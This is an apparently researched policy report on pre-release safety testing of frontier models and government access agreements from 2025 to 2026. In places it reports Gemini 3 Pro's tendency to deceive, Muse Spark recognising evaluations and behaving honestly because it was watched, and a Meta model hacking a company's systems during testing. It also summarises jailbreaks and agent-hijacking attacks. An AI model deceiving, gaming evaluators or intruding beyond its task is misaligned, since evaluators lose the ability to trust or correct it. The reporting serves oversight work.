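Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was on its way. The spokesperson mentioned "assurance evaluations", Google's term for internal checks by evaluators outside the team that built the model. Google did not answer when asked whether the British or American institute had evaluated the model, according to *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025).

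On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that the report was missing because the release was "experimental". She said Google would release such a model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish its safety results when it went into production.

The first model card, Google's name for a short system card, appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had only a brief section on safety, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version, which mentioned "third-party external testers" but didn't name them.

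The longer card gives some idea of what outside testers could have added. Google sets an alert threshold for each serious risk, well below the level it considers dangerous. If a model stays under the threshold, Google assumes the models it builds before the next round of tests will be safe too. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google concluded the model was still below the dangerous level, but promised to test more often and speed up its work on safeguards.

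Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), as updated on 9 May, also omitted what outside testers found about chemical weapons risks. Google's staff did not run open-ended expert assessments of these risks and relied on the outside testers to include chemistry, but the card reported only the company's internal results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, later gave more detail about the outside tests, drawing on Google's technical report and the company's answers to a survey. Google's outside testers could query the model with its safety filters switched off. This was deeper access than customers had, but the model was still trained to refuse harmful requests, whereas OpenAI had also supplied versions of GPT-5 without such training. Google paid its testers and let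 them choose their methods. Google's own experts then rated how harmful the model's answers were and wrote the reports.

One of Google's outside testers had continuous access for more than three weeks and at most five, longer than the three-week maximum that OpenAI reported for GPT-5. But Google's answers about access were about the version released on 6 May, and the public had already received a version in March. If the tester's access ended when the May version came out, it began in April at the earliest, at least a week after the March release. Google still counted this as testing before deployment.

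### The parliamentarians' letter and Google's reply

The activist group PauseAI UK published the lawmakers' open letter on 29 August 2025. The letter had 60 signatories according to press reports, and PauseAI's website now lists 63. They include former defence secretary Lord Browne, digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the commitments it made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and called this "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

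PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists the lawmakers' three demands. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and independent groups that test each model, with the exact dates of their work. Meeting the third demand would have settled most of the uncertainty about access to Gemini.

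Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). A reader could easily take this to mean that UK AISI had tested the model before its release.

In a fuller answer to Time, Google said it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after the model's release on 25 March. It said it had also shared the model with outside experts, including Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis. This is good evidence that the institute did not have the model before release, because Google had no reason to make up something that helped its critics. Google's answer does not show how long after 25 March the institute received the model, or whether the outside experts had it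 earlier.

PauseAI chose Google partly because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Joseph Miller, the group's director, told Time that other companies appeared to have broken their pledges too. OpenAI, for example, had taken 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same time Google took to publish its first model card. Miller wanted regulation to replace voluntary promises. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said before the 2024 election that he would require leading companies to share their safety tests, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI.

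### What counts as deployment

Google promised in Seoul to assess risks before deploying a model. If an experimental release does not count as deployment, Google could release a model to the public in March, let outsiders test it in April and May, and still claim to have kept that promise. But those tests came too late if a model is deployed once anyone can use it.

The case for a trial release is reasonable, but it fits a small trial better than what Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users find problems that testers miss, and Google can still alter or withdraw the model. A company that had to finish every report before showing a model to anyone might also rush its tests. But within days of the launch, Google had offered the model to all its free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions, and announced that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap".

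On 16 April, Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's label to "preview", but PauseAI described it as essentially the same model. Google's model card supports this. According to a footnote, Google later renamed the version it had called a preview "Experimental (03-25)". Neither label marked the final stage of release. Google planned to publish its full technical report only after making the 2.5 series "generally available", and a longer report followed in late June. In September, Hersey reported that civil society groups saw this novel way of releasing models as a way of failing to meet the commitments.

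Google did not necessarily break every promise its critics cited, even if the March release was a deployment. In *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI argues that Google violated only the spirit of the Seoul pledge to assess risks before deployment, by publishing its first report late and leaving out external testing. It accuses Google of explicitly violating another Seoul pledge, to explain how outsiders take part in those assessments, because Google would not tell reporters whether governments had tested the model.

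The second accusation is stronger. Google could answer that the pledge has no deadline and that it did eventually explain. The commitments also let companies withhold sensitive commercial information in some cases. But Google gave the name of a government tester to a magazine in August, so the name is unlikely to have been sensitive enough to withhold in April.

Google's decision to give the UK institute the model late is harder to call a breach. The Seoul commitment on outside evaluations was loosely worded and referred to home governments, which for Google means the US government. Google's White House promise of external testing before release is firmer, and the company's boasts about Gemini 2.5 Pro put the model within that promise's scope. Whether Google kept the promise depends on whether any outside tester had the model before 25 March, and no published date shows whether one did.

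### The outside tests of Gemini 3

When Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, it named three of its outside testers: Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The UK institute also had the model before release, according to the premise of a January 2026 parliamentary question, which Kanishka Narayan did not correct in his reply (Parallel Parliament). Neither the question nor the reply specifies how long the institute had the model or how much access it was given.

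Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) summarises the outside evaluators' findings by type of risk but does not identify which group did each test.

| Risk | What the outside evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | The model could save trained people time, but had little or even negative value for others |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | "Moderate" potential for misuse, the second step on a scale of four, with answers too incomplete to help much |
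| Cyberattacks | Faster than people at some well-defined tasks, but weaker on hard ones |
| Extremism and harm to democracy | Few overtly harmful replies to about 75,000 prompts |
| Sabotage of AI research | More capable than earlier Gemini models, but unreliable at complex sabotage |
| Deception | A substantial tendency to deceive in certain limited circumstances |

This was a clear improvement on the first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google reported what outsiders had found, including some unwelcome results, and used their work when it concluded that the model had not reached a dangerous level. But readers had to rely on Google's summaries, which contain few numbers and little detail about the evaluators' scenarios. METR's own report on GPT-5 had given readers much more to check.

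The most critical finding was on deception. Google's experts accepted that the model might deceive users in rare situations that could arise in real work. They thought it was very unlikely to cause severe harm this way, because it was too poor at hiding its actions and understanding its own circumstances. In Google's tests, it passed one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges.

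However, the outside evaluators had tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google justified this by pointing out that the final version had shown no material change in capability. That is a reasonable answer for the weapons and cyber tests, which measure what a model can do, but a weak one for deception tests, because further training can change how a model tends to behave without changing its abilities much. Apollo found, for example, that the released version of Claude Opus 4 schemed significantly less than an earlier checkpoint.

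Google had commissioned harder cyberattack tests from an outside company. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the old set, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models. It solved none of the 13 challenges in the new set, which simulated complete attacks with several stages. Google used this result to argue that the model, though above the alert threshold, was still below the dangerous level.

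Google also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories when judging Gemini 3 Pro. The trial measured whether access to AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone. Because the trial used an older model, it could not show how much more help Gemini 3 Pro might give.

Google told the public more than most developers do about how it trained its model's reasoning. It disclosed that it had not rewarded Gemini 3 Pro for the content of its reasoning traces, apart from a penalty for long reasoning and some minor exceptions. METR had needed a confidential checklist to get similar information from OpenAI. But Google did not state whether its outside evaluators could read the traces.

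### The memorandum with the UK institute

On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the launch of Gemini 3, Google DeepMind announced a memorandum of understanding with the UK institute. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described it as an expansion from testing into basic research. Google would share access to its "proprietary models, data and ideas", and the two sides would publish joint reports and hold technical discussions.

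They chose to study how to monitor a model's reasoning, which could eventually help testers deal with evaluation awareness. They would also study models that follow instructions correctly but still harm a user's wellbeing, and simulate real tasks to predict how AI will affect work.

Isaac and Larter wrote that Google had worked with the institute since November 2023 to test its "most capable models". They did not say whether the tests took place before release, and the history of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why the timing matters. The terms they described include no right to see the next Gemini before the public does, no minimum testing window, and no promise to supply every new model. Research access can still be valuable without these commitments, since a team studying how to read a model's reasoning may need months with one model more than a few weeks with each new one.

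Google's wider policy leaves it similar freedom. Under its safety framework, last revised in April 2026, Google DeepMind involves outside parties "where required or appropriate". It added an agreement with the US institute in May. In July its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for much stronger oversight by an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

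### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and at first restricted access to it. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, the company had said it would admit only a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, to keep the model away from hackers. However, Google DeepMind also published praise from business customers who had tried the model, including the makers of a tool for lawyers, so cybersecurity experts were not the only early users.

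On 12 October Narayan, by then in the cabinet, confirmed in a speech at Imperial College London that the UK institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon. He said its scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations", which leaves the start date unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* described the tests as a resumption after the Trump administration had blocked access from abroad. If so, the institute may well have received the model after the 30 September announcement and after Google's first customers did.

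The British tests still count as pre-deployment access if they began before Google opened the model to the public, but a limited release to selected customers came first. Narayan presented the result as a success for British diplomacy. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Washington and the developers for weeks to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He sounded less certain about the future, telling reporters that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

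### What Apollo and METR received

Google has named Apollo as a tester of both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3. For Gemini 3, Apollo probably ran the tests for deception, its speciality, and perhaps those for sabotage. If so, it worked on an earlier version of the model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google let outsiders at most query the model with the filters off, so Apollo did not receive the weights or a version without refusal training.

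It is less clear whether METR had access to Google's models. Google itself ran Gemini 3 Pro on research tasks using METR's software, which does not show that METR had access to the model. Google did not name METR among its testers for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3, but it described its lists as examples, so METR may have had access that Google did not mention. On Gemini 4 Argon, Narayan spoke only about the UK institute, so his announcement is not evidence either way about Apollo or METR.

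## Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the developers without agreements

By the end of 2024, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had each let a government institute test at least one unreleased model. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had also endorsed government testing at Bletchley, but none of them appears to have confirmed such a test of its own models by then. Meta's case matters most because it published the weights of its main models until 2025 and could not have withdrawn them if someone later found a dangerous ability.

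### Meta's promises and the Llama models

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, three days before it joined the White House commitments and promised external testing before release. Contract workers and outside vendors had already helped it look for harmful answers in Llama 2, so it had experience with outside testers whom it paid and directed. It later joined the looser pledges made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

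Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025, all without a reported government test beforehand. Politico's sources said in April 2024 that Meta had not given the UK institute its upcoming model. The joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B began about three months after Meta released the model for download.

Meta may not have broken its White House promise, which covered only models beyond the existing frontier and allowed a hired contractor to do the testing. But Meta still had no access agreement with the US institute nearly two years after the institute signed its first ones, which weakens Nick Clegg's defence that Meta's main relationship was with that institute.

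### The outside tests of Muse Spark

On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs. Meta did not release the weights, which *Life After Llama* describes as a turn away from its open-weight strategy, and at first offered the model only through its own products. Muse Spark was not the strongest model at the time. It scored 47 on a coding index, compared with 57 for GPT-5.4, so the White House promise of 2023 probably did not cover it either.

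Meta claimed when it launched Muse Spark that the model had undergone extensive evaluation before deployment, Fortune (2026) reported. Meta published the evidence 20 days later in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*.

At least four groups of outsiders tested Muse Spark around the time of its release.

| Outside tester | What it tested | Before the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| A human red team | Jailbreaks | Yes |
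| Apollo | Alignment, on a near-launch checkpoint | Very probably |
| Irregular | Cyberattacks | Probably |
| Gray Swan, a security company | Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | Unclear |

The red team's work is the firmest evidence that outsiders had early access to the model. The team found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them in its assistant before the launch.

More troublingly, Apollo found that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen in any model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the organisation's list of its evaluations, also includes this result. The model often recognised Apollo's scenarios as traps and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Two months earlier, the same problem had kept Apollo from reaching any meaningful result on Claude Opus 4.6.

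Meta investigated further and found that in 19.8% of samples from public benchmarks, Muse Spark's output included a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2.0% of samples from Meta's internal benchmarks. Meta found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous abilities or was relevant to the launch decision, and Meta concluded that its safety assessment still held.

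That conclusion depends on the suspicions of being tested that the model wrote down, because Meta could not count any others. Meta itself acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could adjust its answers to make the whole assessment look credible, and that behavioural tests alone could not rule this out. The difference between public and internal benchmarks still suggests that the internal ones were harder for the model to recognise as tests.

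Irregular tested Muse Spark at the start of a new collaboration with Meta. It used short hacking tasks and longer scenarios in which the model had to link several stages of an attack. The model solved four of the six hard or expert-level tasks at least once but completed none of the scenarios. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* concludes that the model did not materially change the cyber threat. Irregular did not date the test, but it probably took place before the launch, because Meta's evidence for its launch decision included a score of zero on the same set of scenarios.

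Gray Swan's results were less favourable. In its benchmark, 6.7% of single attempts to hijack Muse Spark succeeded, compared with 0.2% to 1.2% for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta replied that most of these attacks needed connections to other companies' tools, which its assistant did not yet have.

Meta's scientists also ran PropensityBench before the release, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New AI Model*. The university's researchers designed the benchmark with Scale AI. This testing does not count as outside access, because Meta's own staff did it.

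The summary of Meta's report names no government institute and gives no testing window for any outsider. Meta's staff used a reduced-safeguard version of the model, one without alignment training, but the summary does not specify whether outsiders could use it. Some of the public may have had the model before the testers did, because Meta gave early checkpoints to a small percentage of its users before the general release. It did so after a preliminary risk assessment and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. This trial was much more limited than Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users.

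The largest gap in outside testing of Muse Spark concerns chemical and biological weapons. Meta judged that without safeguards the model probably reached the company's "high risk" level in this area, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The named outside evaluators mostly worked on deception and cybersecurity. Government testers with access to secret information about weapons programmes might have added most on chemical and biological weapons, the area where Meta considered its model most dangerous.

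### The pressure on Meta in June 2026

On 23 June 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was pressing Meta by email to submit its models for voluntary review, citing four people familiar with the confidential request. By then OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreements with the US institute (Guldogan, 2026, *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*). The newspaper's sources called Meta the only major American developer without one.

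Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, cautioned that the account rested on the newspaper's reporting and not on any official disclosure. That caution is fair for the emails, but Meta itself confirmed that it had not yet signed an agreement. It told Reuters that it was working through the details and added, "we hope to sign the agreement soon", according to The Straits Times' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*.

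Meta did not explain the delay. It had endorsed the administration's aims in the same statement, so it was not refusing in principle. It could also delay without a legal penalty. The executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process, although Guldogan describes the order as requiring companies to submit their models.

Sixteen days after the report, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and for the first time let outside developers build on the model. The new version solved 92.9% of the hacking challenges in the public benchmark Cybench, up from 65.4% for the first Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says the company could no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk from the model without safeguards.

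The US government was especially interested in cyberattack abilities, but there is no public statement that the US institute tested Muse Spark 1.1 before its release. Meta reported outside red-teaming and gave a small group of external users access to the model before launch. The model was less dangerous than its Cybench score suggests. On the scenarios that require a complete attack, it succeeded 0.5% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5.

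Meta kept talking to the government over the summer. The White House invited Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to a meeting on 4 August about voluntary cyber tests, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). On 5 August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems while Irregular was testing it.

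When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it held back the strongest reasoning mode for more safety testing. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company had not yet had to pause any work over safety, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A company can hold back a feature to run its own tests, so the delay does not show that a government was involved.

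No public record shows that Meta had signed the agreement by December 2026. It may have signed without announcing it, since the agreements are voluntary and their full terms are private. But Meta had good reason to publicise a signature after the reports in June, so its silence makes an unannounced signing less likely. On the available evidence, Meta has opened its newest models to outside evaluators, but neither the American nor the British institute is confirmed to have tested a Meta model before release.

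### xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, endorsed government testing at Bletchley and joined the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. It published one the following month. No outside test before that release appears to have been reported at the time. In January 2026 the British government declined to say whether xAI had given the UK institute early access to its latest model.

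The clearest change came on 5 May 2026, when the US institute announced an agreement with xAI that provides for evaluations before release. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* describes the new agreements as building on earlier partnerships with the companies, but no earlier agreement between xAI and the institute seems to be public.

The agreement put xAI formally ahead of Meta, but neither xAI nor the institute appears to have named a Grok model that government testers examined before its release. An agreement is good evidence that both sides expect testing, but it does not confirm that any particular test took place. Less is public about outside testing of xAI's models than of Meta's, because Meta named Apollo and published its most awkward finding.

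Microsoft signed an agreement with the US institute on the same day and announced a similar one with the UK institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* covers the US institute's agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft is the only company in this section known to have agreements with both institutes.

Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* said the work would include testing the company's frontier models and assessing their safeguards, but named no model and gave no dates. The institutes had tested several OpenAI models that Microsoft sells to its customers, but OpenAI had arranged that access, so those tests don't show whether Microsoft would give them access to a model it had built itself. No test of a Microsoft-built model is confirmed.

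There is less public evidence of Amazon giving governments access to its models than of any other large American company doing so. Amazon joined the White House commitments, and its cloud division was on the Bletchley list. In 2025 it published a risk assessment of Nova Premier, then its most capable model, which combined automated benchmarks, expert red-teaming and trials of how much the model helped people. Outside specialists took part in some of this work, but Amazon was applying its own safety framework. Neither the American nor the British institute has announced a pre-release test of a Nova model.

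Press reports in June 2026 called Meta the only major developer without a US agreement, although they did not list Amazon among the companies that had one. The newspaper's sources probably did not count Amazon as a major developer of frontier models. Calling Meta the "last holdout" therefore exaggerates how complete the American system was and leaves out Amazon, whose standing was no clearer than Meta's.

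### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, a French company, and Cohere, a Canadian one, joined the Seoul commitments, and Mistral had also been on the Bletchley list. Neither has a confirmed pre-release test by the American or British institute. Because neither company is based in the United States or Britain, the lack of such a test is weaker evidence of reluctance than it is for Meta, whose own government was asking for access.

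Both companies have also published the weights of important models. Once the weights are public, the institutes can test those models without an agreement, as they do with Chinese models.

### Tests of Chinese models after release

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot publish the weights of many of their best models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, joined the Seoul commitments, but no Chinese company is known to have given the American or British institute a model before release. Both sides have reason to be cautious, since a Chinese company would be giving a foreign government advance knowledge of its product, and an American institute would have to trust a copy supplied by a company under Chinese law.

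The US institute instead waits for the release and downloads the model. At the end of September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker.

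Testers who download a model get deeper access than OpenAI or Anthropic normally grants. They can fine-tune the model, examine its internals and keep the same copy for years. They need no confidentiality agreement, so the developer cannot cut findings from the report. But the US institute's results came about eight months after DeepSeek released R1, the oldest of the three models. By then users around the world had their own copies, and the institute could only advise people on whether to use them.

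The American government also wants American companies to win the competition with China, so it has a conflict of interest when it evaluates DeepSeek. Open weights partly address this problem, because any laboratory can download the same model and repeat the tests.

Meta's work on Muse Spark shows how convenient open-weight models are for testers. Meta compared Muse Spark's skill at social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) with that of DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3. It chose these open-weight models because closed models, available only through their developers' services, refused too many of the requests. Muse Spark scored 57.3, Kimi 54.0, Qwen 47.2 and DeepSeek 41.2.

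### Whether early access helps with open-weight models

Open-weight developers can argue that early access adds little in their case. One institute with a two-week testing window has far less time and fewer people than the thousands of researchers who can study published weights. Much of the institutes' work on closed models is finding ways around safeguards so that the developer can repair them. This would be wasted on open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can remove most safeguards by fine-tuning. And if a new model is no more capable than others that people can already download, delaying its release doesn't keep any dangerous capability from them.

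Meta's results give some support to this last point. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on high-risk steps in acquiring, making and using chemical and biological weapons. One of them scored 56.3 on the biological tasks, compared with 50.0 for Muse Spark, and both scored 92.0 on the practical execution of an attack. Yet Meta considered Muse Spark dangerous enough in this area to need extensive safeguards. The comparison is incomplete because Meta also based its risk rating on many other tests, but it suggests that some abilities a closed developer tries to restrict are already public.

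The reply is that nobody can recall published weights, whereas a developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model. Thousands of researchers may later describe the danger in more detail, but they can't undo the release. The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before publication, so advance warning is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one.

Testers of open-weight models should concentrate more on what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning than on whether it refuses requests in its original form. OpenAI tested the effects of hostile fine-tuning before it released its gpt-oss models. Meta left this out of its Muse Spark assessment because users could not obtain the weights. That was reasonable for a closed model, but the same assessment of a Llama model would have missed one of the main risks.

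How much early access helps therefore depends mostly on whether the new model can do something that no downloadable model can. If the model only catches up with existing ones, the developers' argument is good, and waiting to test it until after release does the public little harm. The argument fails for an open-weight model that surpasses the others in biology or cyberattacks, because a few weeks of testing could stop an irreversible release or give defenders time to prepare. American officials nevertheless told developers that the government's planned voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models such as Llama and Nvidia's Nemotron, according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026).

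## The US agreements and executive order of 2026

In early 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still the only developers with published agreements to give the US institute early access to their models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, news outlets reported on 4 May that Mythos had prompted the Trump administration to consider an executive order making government review before release mandatory. The next day the institute announced three more agreements, all voluntary.

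### The agreements of 5 May

The new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover testing before release, assessment afterwards, and joint research. NIST described the working methods in more detail than in 2024. Developers frequently gave the institute versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Evaluators from other agencies could take part and gave regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

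The agreements also support testing in classified settings. This helps most with questions about weapons, because government experts can't type secret information into a model running on a company's ordinary servers.

By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced, unreleased models. The total also includes tests done after release, probably among them tests of the Chinese models that the institute downloaded, and NIST did not break it down by developer. It is therefore a poor measure of how often American companies gave early access.

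The institute had also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Tom's Hardware identified these as the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST did not explain what had changed, and its notice mentions no minimum testing window for any of the five companies. Meta had not signed, although the website claimed that every major American developer now took part.

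### The review process in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Much of it concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure, but section 3 deals with early access to AI models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary process. The text in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) implies the following steps for a developer that takes part:

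1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is still building is a "covered frontier model". Officials assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark and compare the result with a threshold they have set.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, makes the decision after consulting White House advisers and the civilian cyber defence agency, CISA.
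3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". The government must protect the model against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders.
4. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. These partners receive the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

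The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five and still comply. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be weeks before the public release. If the government keeps its access during the partners' trial, it could therefore have more than 30 days with the model before that release.

Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. On the UK institute's timetable, 30 days is enough for automated tests and some manual work by experts, while 90 days is also enough for full expert attacks and trials with human participants. Still, 30 days would be slightly longer than METR had with GPT-5 and would meet the benchmark in the EU's code of practice.

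The review is narrower than the institute's own work, which also tests for biological and chemical risks, because the benchmark measures only cyber abilities. The review would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The order gives the institute no role of its own, and its parent body, NIST, is only among those consulted on the design.

Wilson Sonsini pointed out that an intelligence agency makes the decision, rather than a civilian regulator that writes public rules. Developers will see the government's assessments only "as appropriate", and the government has no deadline for answering them. Since the evidence is classified and the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", a developer has little basis for challenging a decision.

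In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu pointed out that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. Liu proposed adding independent assessors from government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on it. Liu's proposal would preserve that secrecy, because the centres already have secure facilities and contracts with the Defense Department.

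The last part of section 3 rules out using the section to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this leaves gaps in coverage. A major developer could stay out, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks.

The order sets no penalty for staying out, but lawyers at the firm Skadden advised developers to expect some pressure to join, because a company that stayed out might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). The law firm Wilson Sonsini identified a larger gap in the protection for developers. The clause against licensing does not mention export controls, and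 a model with strong enough cyber abilities to be covered by the order would be a natural candidate for them. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration imposed export controls on two models.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. It gave Mythos, the less restricted version, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

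Both the American and British governments had tested Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, though Anthropic did not give dates for either government's tests. Together with private evaluators and Anthropic's own staff, they spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company said Anthropic had also notified the US government of the release several times and heard no objection (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)).

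On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned the administration that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. At least five other companies called senior officials that night or the next morning.

The administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The talks lasted about 24 hours and involved Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Politico's account in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not describe the threat.

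Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Fortune (2026), citing a copy obtained by Bloomberg, reported that the letter warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that night.

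The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had imposed the controls reluctantly after he refused (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

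Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. It also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests another motive. A ban on foreign users makes some sense if officials feared that China had access to Mythos, but less sense as a response to a jailbreak, which an American could use just as easily. However, officials may have chosen export controls because they were the fastest legal tool available, so the form of the ban doesn't establish the motive.

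Early access did not prevent the dispute. Both governments had already tested Fable's safeguards, but there was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a developer has to withdraw a model. Anthropic acknowledged this afterwards and proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find.

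### What Anthropic offered the government

On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The administration lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

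Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sets out what the company would do for the government in future:

- It would give designated government partners "expanded early access" to models that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the evaluators.
- It would tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let officials test the repairs.
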